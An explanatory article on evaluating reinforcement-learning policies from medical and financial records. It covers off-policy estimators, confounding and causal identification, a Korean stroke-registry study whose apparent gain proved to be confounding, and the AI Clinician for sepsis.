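# Causal identification, data governance and human intervention as preconditions for deploying learned policies in healthcare and finance

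## Learned policies and the scores they are judged by

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program makes or studies many choices, receives a number after each one that measures how well things went, and adjusts its rule for choosing to raise the total. That rule, called a policy, maps what is known about a situation to an action. Researchers have trained policies to choose drug doses in intensive care, to sell blocks of shares and to set credit limits.

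In medicine and finance, researchers mostly train learned policies on records of past decisions, then report a score, such as the survival rate or profit the policy would have achieved. This score often beats that of the doctors or traders who made those decisions. Whether anyone should use the policy is a separate question, which depends on whether the records support causal conclusions and on data governance, meaning the rules for how people make, time, alter and share the records. It also depends on limits to loss or harm that hold whatever the policy recommends, and on whether someone can overrule or stop the system.

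### States, actions and rewards

*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines the standard terms. At each decision time, the learner observes a state, which describes the current situation, and selects an action. It then receives a reward, a number coded so that higher is better, and the state changes. The history is the sequence of states, actions and rewards so far. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state or history, and its value is the total reward expected if it were followed.

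A much-studied medical example is sepsis, dangerous organ failure that follows infection. Intensive-care doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, framed this as a learning problem using the records of 19,275 patients. Their state summarised 47 patient features, including vital signs and laboratory results, in four-hour steps. They divided the doses of each treatment into five levels, giving 25 possible actions per step. The reward was zero until the last step, then positive if the patient survived and negative if not.

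A learned policy can depend heavily on how the state is defined. In one experiment, the same team grouped patients' measurements into 100 clusters, used the cluster as the state, and learned a policy. When they repeated this with different random starting points for the clustering, the new policies agreed with the original on only about 26% of treatment choices.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders*, Cheridito and Weiss (2025) consider a trader who must sell a block of shares before a deadline. The state consists of the best prices on offer, the volumes waiting near those prices, the recent flow of orders, the time, the number of shares still unsold and the queue positions of the trader's own orders. An action divides the unsold shares into some to sell immediately at the market price, some to offer at specified higher prices and some to hold back.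 The reward compares the cash from each interval's sales with what the same shares would have fetched at the opening bid. The trader sells any shares left at the deadline at whatever price the market gives.

### Why learners fall back on records

Reinforcement learning achieved its famous successes through trial and error on a huge scale. Gazi and colleagues cite the program that beat champion human drivers at the racing game Gran Turismo. Its developers trained it entirely in simulation, where a crash does no harm, and the rules of the race stayed the same when it raced the champions.

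Gottesman and colleagues note that nobody wants to experiment on patients without some evidence that the new treatment strategy may be better than current practice. Even where the stakes are low, as with a phone app that prompts people to exercise, users can delete the app if it sends too many badly timed prompts. In markets, every experimental order costs money, and conditions may change before the learner has placed enough orders to learn from.

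In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns from fixed records without trying any actions itself. The behaviour policy is the decision-making that produced the records, whether by doctors at the bedside or by an older trading program. Off-policy evaluation uses data recorded under the behaviour policy to estimate how a new policy would perform. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish seeing from doing. An offline program learns only by seeing, but a hospital wants to know what would happen if the program's decisions were carried out. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, warns that the term "off-policy" means only that the two policies differ, and supplies none of the assumptions needed to estimate the new policy's performance from the old policy's data.

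### How a score comes out of the records

The earliest method is importance sampling. It keeps the recorded outcomes but changes how much each one counts. For $N$ recorded histories with total rewards $R_n$, the estimated value of the new policy is

$$\hat V=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n R_n,\qquad w_n=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi_e(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

where $\pi_e$ is the policy under evaluation and $\pi_b$ the behaviour policy. Each factor in the weight $w_n$ compares how likely the new policy was to take the recorded action with how likely the doctors were to take it. If the new policy would certainly give a drug that doctors give to one such patient in five, a treated patient gets a weight of 5 and stands in for the four who went without. An untreated patient gets a weight of zero.

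Multiplying the weights across steps leaves few patient histories that count towards the score. If doctors have an 80% chance at every step of doing what the new policy would do, only about 5.5% of histories still agree with the policy after 13 steps, the average length of stay in the sepsis data. Each of those histories gets a weight of about 18, and the rest get zero. Agreement in the real data was far rarer. Gottesman and colleagues found that, of 3,855 patients in the test data, on average only 25 had nonzero weight, and these had unusually short stays of 3.7 steps. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common action left only 167 patients with nonzero weight.

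Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $N$. On the sepsis data, the unweighted estimators produced values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to +100, while the weighted ones stayed realistic. Weighting introduces some bias in small samples, but Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, compared thirty-three estimators and found that the weighted ones usually came closer to the true value.

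Fitted Q-evaluation uses no weights at all. The analyst fits a function $Q(s,a)$ that predicts the reward from the state and the action, at first for a single step. Then the analyst gives every recorded step a new target, made of the reward at that step plus the current prediction for the next state, on the supposition that the new policy chooses there:

$$y_t=r_t+\gamma\sum_{a}\pi_e(a\mid s_{t+1})\,Q_{k-1}(s_{t+1},a)$$

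The factor $\gamma$, at most 1, discounts later rewards. The analyst refits $Q$ to these targets repeatedly, and with each pass the final outcome affects estimates one step earlier in the history. The score is the average of the final $Q$ over the patients' starting states, with the new policy choosing the actions. The method uses every history, including those where the doctors acted differently from the new policy, but $Q$ extrapolates where the records contain few examples of an action.

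Doubly robust estimators combine the two approaches, using weights to correct the errors of a fitted prediction. None of these methods is reliably the most accurate. In tests by Voloshin and colleagues, the best hybrid they recommend came within 10% of the top performer in 30% of conditions, and long sequences and large differences between the two policies made all the methods less accurate. They could measure this because they worked in simulated environments, where they ran the new policy 10,000 times to find its true value, a figure that a hospital doesn't have.

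Another option is to run the policy in a simulator. In medicine, analysts build the simulator by using the same records to fit a model of how patients' states change. The resulting estimates tend to be too high. On the scale that Gottesman and colleagues used, a value of about 50 already meant that no patient died, but their model-based estimate reached 70, which would require every patient to survive and stays to be much shorter.

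In finance, a learned policy can be scored with a backtest. The analyst replays recorded prices, has the policy choose a position at each date from the information available then, multiplies that position by the return that followed and subtracts costs. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets*, count fees, the spread between buying and selling prices, delay and financing among those costs. Price records have one advantage over medical charts because they show what every position would have earned, including positions nobody took, while a chart shows the result of only one course of treatment. This advantage holds only if the policy's own trades do not move prices, because recorded data does not react to simulated trades, as Cheridito and Weiss point out.

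Backtests also go wrong in more ordinary ways. If a firm tries 20 worthless strategies and accepts any that passes a test with a 5% false-positive rate, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one "success" (assuming the tests are independent). Zhu and Cai describe a celebrated trading profit that disappeared once researchers removed information that was not yet available at the time of the trades. They also distinguish a historical test labelled "out of sample" from a trading record that somebody committed to in advance.

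Some sepsis and ventilation studies evaluated policies more simply, by plotting mortality against the gap between the dose the policy recommended and the dose the doctor gave. Mortality was lowest where the gap was zero, which seemed to favour the policy. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same plot for a policy that picked doses at random and for one that never treated anyone, and got much the same U-shaped curve. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, which is enough to produce this shape.

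### Three conditions for a causal answer

The U-shaped curves are a case of confounding, the distortion that occurs when something influences both the action and the outcome. Analysts need causal identification to rule out confounding and to make a score mean what people take it to mean. Causal identification requires that the data and the stated assumptions allow only one answer about what an action would cause. Rawat gives the conditions for a sequence of decisions. In these conditions, $H_k$ is the recorded history just before decision $k$, $A_k$ is the action, and $Y(\bar a)$ is the outcome that would follow if the whole sequence of actions $\bar a$ were taken.

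Consistency requires that if a person's recorded actions were $\bar a$, the recorded outcome equals $Y(\bar a)$, and likewise for the intermediate states. This depends on each action label referring to one definite action. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, notes that a chart may record a doctor's order but not whether anyone delivered the drug. Rawat lists well-defined actions as a separate assumption, along with no interference, which means that one person's treatment does not change another's outcome.

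The assumption of no unmeasured confounding must hold at each decision. Given $H_k$, the action $A_k$ must be independent of all the states and outcomes that could follow, under every possible continuation. Doctors can act on anything in the record, but the assumption fails if they also act on something outside it that predicts how the patient will fare.

Overlap requires that, in every history the new policy would reach, the behaviour policy had some chance of taking each action the new policy might take. Formally, $\pi_b(a\mid h)>0$ whenever $\pi_e(a\mid h)>0$. Rawat adds that overlap alone does not guarantee a usable estimate, because behaviour-policy probabilities close to zero produce very large weights.

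Analysts can examine overlap by counting, but Gottesman and colleagues state that no statistical quantity can verify that the records contain every confounder. Analysts therefore have to justify that assumption from knowledge of the disease and of how doctors make decisions. The 2026 version of *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* treats the assumption as an input to the learner, separate from the data.

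### A drug that saves lives and looks deadly

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, half are severely ill. A drug cuts deaths from 50% to 45% among severe cases and from 10% to 5% among mild ones. Doctors give it to 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild patients. The last two columns of the table show the importance weights for two candidate policies.

| Patients | Number | Deaths | Weight, "treat everyone" | Weight, "treat no one" |
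|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, treated | 400 | 180 | 1.25 | 0 |
| Severe, untreated | 100 | 50 | 0 | 5 |
| Mild, treated | 100 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Mild, untreated | 400 | 40 | 0 | 1.25 |

In the raw records, 185 of the 500 treated patients died, which is 37%, against 90 of the 500 untreated, which is 18%. The drug appears to double the risk of death. da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, give the general form of the error. With $u$ for the confounder, here severity, the observed average and the average under intervention are

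$$E[R\mid a]=\sum_u E[R\mid a,u]\,P(u\mid a),\qquad E[R\mid do(a)]=\sum_u E[R\mid a,u]\,P(u)$$

The formulas differ only in the last term. Among treated patients, 80% have severe cases, so the observed death rate is 0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 5% = 37%. If everyone received the drug, half would have severe cases, and the death rate would be 0.5 × 45% + 0.5 × 5% = 25%. The same calculation for no treatment gives 30%, so the drug saves five lives per hundred patients.

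Weighting gives the same answer. For "treat everyone", each treated severe patient counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times and each treated mild patient 1/0.2 = 5 times, so the estimate is 1.25 × 180 + 5 × 5 = 250 deaths per 1,000. For "treat no one", it is 5 × 50 + 1.25 × 40 = 300. Fitted Q-evaluation also gives these results, because with a single decision it amounts to averaging the four death rates over the right mix of patients.

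Without the severity column, the analyst sees that doctors treated half of all patients, gives each treated patient a weight of 2, and estimates 2 × 185 = 370 deaths per 1,000 for "treat everyone". This is the misleading 37%, but nothing in the calculation looks wrong, and the importance weights pass the standard check that they average 1.

If severity is back in the data but doctors treat every severe patient, the estimated death rate for "treat everyone" is still correct, at 25%. The estimate for "treat no one" is wrong because the data contain no untreated severe patients, and the weight they would need is one divided by zero. Weighted importance sampling therefore uses only the 400 untreated mild patients and gives their death rate, 10%, as the rate for the whole population. This makes withholding the drug from everyone look far better than giving it. Checking the weights does help this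 time, because they average 0.5 instead of 1.

A fitted model would fill the gap with an estimate that depends on the analyst's assumptions. If the analyst assumes that the drug lowers the death rate by the same five points in both groups, untreated severe patients die at 50% and "treat no one" scores 30%. If the analyst assumes that the drug halves the death rate in both groups, as it does among mild patients, untreated severe patients die at 90% and "treat no one" scores 50%. The records fit both models equally well. Without any such assumption, the true death rate under "treat no one" could lie anywhere from 5% to 55%.

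In the sepsis data, Gottesman and colleagues found that a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors scored higher under one weighted estimator than both the doctors and the learned policy, because the only patients whose treatment matched it were low-risk. They also saw learned policies recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of these patients had received aggressive care and they often died, so minimal treatment looked promising even though there was almost no data on it.

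### What a score can be evidence for

A score for an untried policy describes outcomes under actions that, for many of the people in the records, nobody took. The records hold outcomes only for the actions that were taken, so the analyst has to make assumptions about the rest. Different assumptions can fit the same records but yield different scores, as with 30% and 50% above. The analyst makes these assumptions before computing the score, and the computation runs the same way whether or not they are true, so the score is evidence only if they hold and cannot be used to check them.

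A high or precise score is not grounds for believing the assumptions behind it. Scores still have value, and some assumptions can be checked by other means, such as counting untreated patients or asking doctors what they look at. Rawat simulates a machine whose hidden grade affects both the operators' decisions and the machine's wear. The true value of a maintenance rule was 5.34. Estimates that ignored the grade averaged 4.75, with a standard error of 0.004, and more data would have reduced that error without correcting the bias.

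Zhao thinks agreement between several estimators is useful only as a diagnostic, because the estimators share their assumptions. In the drug example with the severity column missing, importance sampling and fitted Q-evaluation both return 37%. Confounding can also enter through the reward, as *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) describes for a reward that includes baseline severity.

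A better response is to report a range instead of a single number. In sensitivity analysis, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the analyst sets a limit on how strongly hidden factors can act and computes the range of values that remain possible. *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2026) extends this to choosing between policies by their worst case, but only for temporary hidden factors, which excludes a patient's underlying frailty because it lasts the whole stay. The ranges reflect the uncertainty but can be wide. If severity is unrecorded and the analyst sets no limit, the death rate under "treat everyone" could be anything from 18.5% to 68.5%.

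Hidden factors are a bigger problem in long sequences of decisions. Rawat reports work by Namkoong and colleagues that caps how far a hidden factor may shift the odds of treatment between two patients with identical records. If the factor can act at only one decision, their comparisons of policies held with a cap above five. If it can act at every decision, the ranges stopped being informative at a cap of around 1.5. In the drug example, severity shifts the odds by a factor of 16. The cap is also another assumption that someone has to justify from outside the data.

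One could accept all of this and still make a serious case that a good trial is the remedy. If a coin toss decides which patients the new policy treats, no hidden factor can influence the choice, and both groups contain every kind of patient. The comparison no longer depends on the old records. If patients under the policy live longer, it hardly matters how confounded or badly kept its training data was. On this view, most of the supposed preconditions are ways of guessing a result that prospective evaluation, a test on new cases as they occur, would measure directly.

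Randomisation prevents confounding, but only for the decisions it covers. Rawat describes a large depression trial, STAR\*D, that randomised patients among specific drugs within the options they were willing to accept. The choice between switching drugs and adding one was not random, so a policy for that choice is still open to confounding. In another trial, of treatments for children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, researchers randomised the first treatment and, for children who did not respond, the second. Their analysis of 138 children produced a clear rule for the first treatment, but every interval for the difference between the two options included zero. A larger trial, or one that randomised the relevant decision, could overcome these limits. It is less clear whether a trial could also replace loss limits or a person able to halt the system, and the answer may differ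 between a hospital ward and a trading desk.

### The evidence ladder

Zhao's survey, published in September 2026, arranges the evidence for healthcare policies on six rungs. The first, formulation, concerns whether the states, actions and rewards reflect the clinical decision. The second, identification, concerns whether historical data can support the comparison at all, and the third, estimation, whether the policy improves expected outcomes. The fourth, stress testing, is a search for plausible changes, for example in the patients or the reward, under which the result no longer holds. The fifth is a prospective study of the policy in the clinical workflow, where doctors may override it. The sixth, lifecycle evidence, covers monitoring after launch.

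On this ladder, a good retrospective score is an early result. Retrospective scoring can weed out policies with poor support before they are used on any patient. Zhao finds that such work dominates the healthcare literature and that acute-care studies commonly draw on one or two intensive-care databases. The survey is a targeted narrative review that pools no results, so the ladder is one researcher's way of sorting evidence, not a finding about which policies go on to succeed. Zhao disagrees with the trial-first view, holding that the higher rungs depend on the lower ones and do not replace them.

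Zhu and Cai give a comparable list for trading systems, with eight kinds of evidence ranging from technical capability alone to independent studies across market conditions. They decline to rank the eight kinds. An audited record of live trading can still come from the one strategy that did well out of many.

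## Stroke drugs in a Korean registry: a gain that was confounding

Most strokes happen because a clot blocks an artery in the brain. Afterwards, patients usually take drugs to prevent another stroke. These are antiplatelets, which stop blood cells called platelets from clumping, or anticoagulants, which act on other parts of the clotting process, often with a statin to lower cholesterol. Guidelines leave some of the choices open, such as how soon to start an anticoagulant after a large stroke. In August 2026 Kihun Rhee, an employee of the Seoul medical AI company JLK, published *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, a study that tried to learn a policy for these choices from hospital records. The learned policy at first appeared to do better than the doctors, but that result did not hold up, and most of the study investigates why.

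The records came from a registry of 129,033 stroke admissions at 20 large referral hospitals in South Korea. Rhee analysed 44,894 admissions that followed a change in Korean guidelines in April 2018 and had a known three-month outcome. About 4,900 other patients from the same period had no recorded outcome, and on average they had arrived with more severe strokes.

The policy chose among six drug strategies, once during acute treatment and once at discharge. At discharge, doctors prescribed two antiplatelets to 58.9% of patients, an anticoagulant with a statin to 16.2%, an antiplatelet with a statin to 15.1%, none of these drugs to 5.6%, an anticoagulant alone to 2.5% and one antiplatelet alone to 1.7%. Rhee tried five families of learning algorithm and 14 reward designs, though not in every combination. In a first comparison, which used the same reward for all five families, none showed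 an improvement over the doctors. The main tests used only one version of one algorithm, conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of actions that are rare in the records.

### How the gain appeared and shrank

The outcome was the modified Rankin Scale, a disability score that runs from 0 for no symptoms to 6 for death. The standard reward was the negative of the score divided by six, with 0.3 subtracted for death and 0.1 added for patients with little or no disability. One point on the scale is therefore worth about 0.167. Rhee takes one point as the smallest difference that matters clinically.

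With this reward, fitted Q-evaluation estimated that the learned policy scored 0.0069 higher than the doctors (p = 0.048, meaning a gap at least this large would occur about 5% of the time if there were no real difference). Rhee then added a penalty for patients who deteriorated within 72 hours, and the gain rose to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). After Rhee removed each patient's initial prognosis from both the disability score and the penalty, the gain fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.291).

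These numbers are all small. The largest, 0.0101, is about 0.06 points on the disability scale, equivalent to one patient in 16 or 17 ending up one point better. The smallest is equivalent to about one patient in 67. Even at face value, the gain with p = 0.0002 was 6% of the smallest difference that matters, so the low p-value does not make the policy a clear advance.

The p-values are also less reliable than they appear, because the 15 estimates behind them share much of their training data. Those estimates came from splitting the same patients five ways under each of three random seeds. When Rhee treated only the three seeds as independent, the gain of 0.0101 remained significant but the gain of 0.0069 did not.

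### Prognosis inside the reward

A patient's disability three months after a stroke depends heavily on how severe the stroke was, and doctors also consider severity when they choose drugs. If the reward is the raw disability score, drugs that doctors mostly give to milder cases will be associated with high rewards whether or not they work, and a policy that favours those drugs may score well because those patients already had better prospects. Rhee calls this reward-embedded confounding. *medR* (2026) describes a similar problem in intensive care, where a robust patient may survive poor treatment and a very sick one may die despite the best care. It proposes rewarding signs that the patient is stabilising and keeping mortality as a separate check.

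Rhee kept the disability score but changed the reward to the difference between each patient's predicted and actual scores at three months. A second model made the predictions from 743 recorded features, leaving out the treatments, and accounted for 70% of the variation in outcomes. A patient with a predicted score of 4 who ends up at 3 now receives a reward of a sixth of a point, while one with a predicted score of 1 who ends up at 1 receives none. The correlation between reward and initial severity fell from −0.52 to −0.05.

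A two-by-two experiment then separated the effect of this change from that of the deterioration penalty. Each cell of the table shows the learned policy's estimated gain over the doctors.

| | Raw disability score | Prognosis removed from score |
|---|---|---|
| No deterioration penalty | +0.0069 | +0.0033 |
| Deterioration penalty | +0.0101 | −0.0065 |

Rhee describes the rows as a raw and an adjusted penalty, but the effects in the study match a comparison of no penalty with a raw one. Removing prognosis lowered the gain by 0.0036 without the penalty and by about 0.0166 with it, an average of 0.0101 (p = 0.001). The drop was significantly larger with the penalty (p = 0.004). Rhee attributes this to the penalty putting more prognosis into the reward, because early deterioration is partly a sign of a severe stroke. Removing prognosis from the penalty as well raised the estimate from −0.0065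 to +0.0025.

Rhee attributes 218.6% of the change from +0.0101 to +0.0025 to confounding in the disability score. This figure is the first fall, 0.0167, divided by the net fall, 0.0076. It exceeds 100% because the first adjustment took the estimate below its final value, which makes it hard to interpret as a share. The table does show that reasonable-looking changes to the reward moved the estimate by more than its own size.

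### An E-value of 18.37

The gain of 0.0101 had passed a standard check for hidden confounding. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, define the E-value as the weakest link that an unrecorded factor would need with both the treatment and the outcome to explain away an observed association. The link is a risk ratio, and for an observed risk ratio $RR$ above 1,

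$$E=RR+\sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

In their example, formula-fed infants were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infection as breast-fed ones, which gives an E-value of 7.26. For the mothers' smoking to explain the whole difference, it would have to be associated with both feeding and death by a factor of about seven, or more strongly with one if less strongly with the other. That seems unlikely, so the result looks fairly robust.

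Rhee reports an E-value of 18.37 for the stroke policy and argues that it did not reveal the problem because E-values concern unrecorded factors, while the problem came from recorded severity that entered through the reward. This explanation is correct but incomplete. An E-value rests on the assumption that the analyst has adjusted properly for every recorded factor, so it cannot show whether the adjustment worked.

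A simpler reason to distrust the figure is how Rhee calculated it. An E-value is computed from a risk ratio, which a difference in policy value is not, so Rhee converted the gain by dividing it by its standard error and taking the exponential. That turns a gain of 0.06 disability points into a risk ratio of about 9.4. It also makes the E-value grow as the estimate becomes more precise. The same gain had an E-value of 18, 36 or 302, depending on how many of the 15 estimates Rhee counted as independent. VanderWeele and Ding say that a larger sample cannot make the E-value for an estimate arbitrarily large.

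For continuous outcomes they suggest $RR\approx e^{0.91d}$, where $d$ is the difference measured in standard deviations. The disability score had a standard deviation of 1.7 points, so $d$ is about 0.036, the risk ratio is about 1.03 and the E-value is about 1.2. A very weak hidden factor could therefore have produced the whole gain. Rhee acknowledges that the conversion is non-standard and probably too generous, and that lower E-values would make the original gains even less robust. Lower values would also weaken the claim that E-values fail here, because 1.2 would already have been a warning.

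### Two other ways to score the policy

A Q-learning program estimates the value of every action as it trains, and researchers sometimes report these estimates as the policy's score. These estimates tend to be too high because the program chooses the action with the highest estimate, which is often one it has overestimated. Fitted Q-evaluation avoids this by fitting a separate function to a fixed policy. Over about 450 training runs, Rhee found that the direct estimates were 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation.

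Importance sampling did not work either. The effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, is roughly the number of equally weighted patients who would give the same precision. For the policy trained on the standard reward, it was 93.6 patients out of 44,894, or 0.21%, while Rhee took 10% as the minimum for a usable estimate. The largest weight was close to $10^{15}$. This happened mainly because the policy recommended an anticoagulant alone far more often than doctors prescribed it. The remaining method was fitted Q-evaluation, which Rhee describes only as the least problematic one available.

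### Does the correction remove real benefit?

The prognosis model learned from patients who had received treatment. If a drug works and doctors reliably give it to a certain kind of patient, the model's predictions for those patients will already include part of the drug's benefit, so comparing outcomes with predictions will understate it. In the previous section's example, a drug that saves five lives per hundred appears to cause 19 extra deaths per hundred among the treated. Comparing each patient's outcome with the average for the same severity instead shows 3.2 fewer deaths per hundred, which correctly makes the drug look helpful but understates its benefit by 36%.

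Rhee applied the same reasoning to statins, which 90% of the patients received, and estimated that the correction could remove at most 27% of a real effect. In simulations with known effects added to the data, the correction removed 24–26%. Allowing for a 27% loss raises the gain from 0.0033 to 0.0045, which is still under 3% of the smallest important difference. The calculation assumes that statins help all patients equally, and it covers only one drug, whereas the policy chooses among six strategies.

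Zhou, Mayer-Hamblett and colleagues (2015) prove in *Residual Weighted Learning for Estimating Individualized Treatment Rules* that subtracting any function of patients' initial characteristics from the outcome shifts the value of every treatment rule by the same amount. Their proof covers a single decision, but it extends to two because the initial prognosis is the same whatever the policy does later. Subtracting prognosis therefore doesn't change the gap between a given policy and the doctors. If the evaluation had compared comparable groups of patients, the correction would have made the estimate less noisy without shrinking it.

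So the fall suggests either that fitted Q-evaluation had not fully adjusted for prognosis, which is in effect Rhee's conclusion, or that something else changed between the runs. The policy did also change, because Rhee trained a new one for each reward, so the scores in the table belong to different policies. The corrected reward also left out the deduction for death and the bonus for good recovery.

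The prognosis model may also have used information known only at discharge. Rhee calls all 743 of its inputs baseline features, but mentions removing only the six treatment columns for this model. For the policy's 421 inputs, which came from the same pool, Rhee mentions removing the disability score at discharge and the length of stay. If those two measurements stayed in the prognosis model, it could have absorbed any benefit that acute treatment had produced by discharge, a possibility the 27% bound does not account for.

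For 35,744 of the same patients, Rhee also used disability after a year as the outcome. These results are cleaner in that neither version of the reward had a separate deduction for death. The gain was 0.0133 (p = 0.001) with the raw score and −0.0004 (p = 0.843) after prognosis was removed from it. A separate analysis of 32,583 patients, which did not involve the prognosis model, found no significant reduction in repeat strokes caused by clots from statins, dual antiplatelets or anticoagulants, but it compared drugs and did not test the learned policy. The results give no good reason to think that the policy would help patients. They do not clearly show how much of the original gain was confounding and how much was ordinary estimation error.

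These results come from one registry, in hospitals that follow guidelines closely. More than 80% of the patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, were already on anticoagulants, so a policy had little room to improve on their care. The records also gave a sequential learner little new information between the two decisions. Of the policy's 421 inputs, 414 were practically the same at both decisions, six recorded the treatment itself, and the last, a 24-hour severity score, was missing for about 80% of patients. Rhee's data were too limited to reliably detect gains below about 0.006, though gains that small could still matter across a whole country's stroke patients. Privacy rules prevent public release of the records, so repeating the analysis requires the registry's approval.

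### When the confounder is not in the records

Rhee could remove confounding by prognosis because the registry recorded so much about each patient. Often the important factor is missing from the data. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of undiagnosed heart failure. It can delay the recognition of sepsis, and therefore antibiotics, and it also makes the patient more likely to die. Emergency patients often have no earlier record at the hospital, so the data may not show the condition.

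One response is the sensitivity analysis introduced earlier. In the marginal sensitivity model, which *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) adopts, the analyst's limit on the hidden factor, $\Lambda$, applies to the odds of treatment. With $X$ for the recorded features and $U$ for the hidden factor,

$$\frac{1}{\Lambda}\le\frac{P(A=1\mid X,U)\,/\,P(A=0\mid X,U)}{P(A=1\mid X)\,/\,P(A=0\mid X)}\le\Lambda$$

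A value of 1 means no hidden confounding, and a value of 2 means that knowing $U$ could at most double or halve the odds. Policymakers choose $\Lambda$ from their prior beliefs. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* recommends trusting an estimate when the range is narrow and collecting more data when it is wide, but a narrow range is reassuring only if the chosen limit is believable. Reporting the limit at which the new policy stops looking better than the old one is more informative, because people who know the clinic can then judge whether hidden factors could be that strong.

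The possible distortions multiply over many decisions, so a factor of 1.5 at each of 13 decisions comes to nearly 200. This is why Namkoong and colleagues assume that hidden factors affect only one decision. In their sepsis example, that decision is whether to give antibiotics on arrival. They assume that a trained team then follows standard protocols based on recorded measurements. Someone would need to check on the ward whether the team does this.

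Proxy methods aim for a single answer instead of a range. *Decision-Aware Proximal Bridge Learning for Optimal Treatment Selection* (2026) sets out the version for one decision. It needs two recorded variables that carry information about the hidden factor: $Z$, which may be related to the treatment but has no effect of its own on the outcome, and $W$, which may be related to the outcome but which neither the treatment nor $Z$ affects. The analyst looks for a "bridge" function $h$ that satisfies

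$$E[\,Y-h(A,W,X)\mid A,Z,X\,]=0$$

and then averages $h(a,W,X)$ over everyone's values of $W$ to get the expected outcome under treatment $a$.

Suppose severity is missing from the records in the drug example, but a blood test $W$ comes back positive in 90% of severe cases and 10% of mild ones. Ordinary adjustment, which compares treated and untreated patients with the same test result, gives death rates of 31% with the drug and 24% without, so the drug still looks harmful. For treated patients, the bridge function is 50% after a positive test and 0% after a negative one. These values average to 45% among severe cases and 5% among mild ones, which are the true death rates under treatment, although the values themselves are not death rates. Half of all patients test positive, so the values average to the correct 25% across the whole population. The same method gives 30% without the drug.

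The analyst cannot see severity, so must use $Z$ to find $h$. If the share of severe cases among treated patients varies with $Z$, each value of $Z$ gives a separate equation, and two are enough to find the two values of $h$. If the share is the same for every value of $Z$, the equations are identical and the method fails. The general requirement that the proxies vary enough with the hidden factor is called completeness. Like the rules about what may affect what, it concerns something nobody has recorded, so it needs a justification from outside the data. The method also needs overlap.

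For sequences of decisions, *Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions Under Unmeasured Confounding* (2025) makes similar assumptions about proxies for both rewards and actions. It also assumes that the current state, including its hidden part, contains everything from the past that matters. Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, combine several datasets when none is sufficient alone, so they must also assume that certain causal relationships are the same in all of them. They use both proxies and instruments, which are variables that affect the outcome only by changing which treatment people get. Rhee tried each hospital's rate of anticoagulant prescribing as an instrument. It predicted treatment well, but 10 of 28 checks found imbalances between patients, a sign that hospitals with different prescribing rates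 also differed in other ways that could affect recovery.

A confounder can also be in the training records but unavailable when the policy is in use. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding*, have in mind cases such as a hospital tool or a credit-limit system that may not take a person's socioeconomic status as an input. Developers often respond by deleting the variable from the training data too. That creates the very problem of an unrecorded confounder, since the people who made the original decisions did use it. The better course is to keep the variable for evaluation and withhold it only from the policy. In the importance weight for each decision,

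$$\frac{\pi_e(A_t\mid H_t^X)}{\pi_b(A_t\mid H_t)}$$

the new policy in the numerator sees only the restricted history $H_t^X$, while the behaviour policy in the denominator depends on the full history $H_t$. This still requires overlap, judged on the full history, and the method offers no protection if a confounder is missing from the training records as well.

In simulations with strong confounding, Kim and colleagues found that deleting the variable led to worse policies and to confidence intervals that usually excluded the true value. They also tested the method on a simulator of Alzheimer's disease, withholding a cognitive test score, four biomarkers and the disease subtype. Deleting these variables did little harm to the learned policy. Giving the policy access to the subtype, however, raised its value by about 6 on the simulator's scale, while none of the other five variables changed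 it by more than 0.14. Correct evaluation cannot replace information that a policy needs when a decision is made, but comparing policies with and without each variable can show which missing measurement would be worth collecting.

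## Vasopressin for septic shock: advice that departs from recorded practice

The stroke policy could improve little on doctors who already followed guidelines closely. Guidelines for septic shock leave more to doctors' judgement, and learned policies have recommended treatment that doctors seldom gave. The further a policy departs from recorded practice, the fewer recorded patients received the treatment it recommends, which leaves less data for evaluating it.

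Septic shock is sepsis in which blood pressure falls so low that the patient needs drugs to raise it. Doctors begin with norepinephrine and may add vasopressin, a hormone that narrows blood vessels in a different way. International guidelines suggest adding vasopressin when norepinephrine alone does not restore blood pressure. But de Nadal (2026) points out in *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* that the guidelines don't specify the norepinephrine dose at which to add it.

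### The AI Clinician

In 2018 Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, the best-known attempt to learn sepsis treatment from records. They developed it on 17,083 intensive-care admissions at one Boston hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions at 128 others. It used the same four-hour steps and 25 dose combinations as the first section's sepsis example. The policy earned 100 points if the patient survived and lost 100 if the patient died. On the test records, weighted importance sampling gave the policy a value of 84.5, against 56.9 for the doctors. The policy recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with the doctors' 17%, and less fluid. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose doses were close to its recommendations, but the sepsis plots described earlier showed that a random policy can produce the same pattern.

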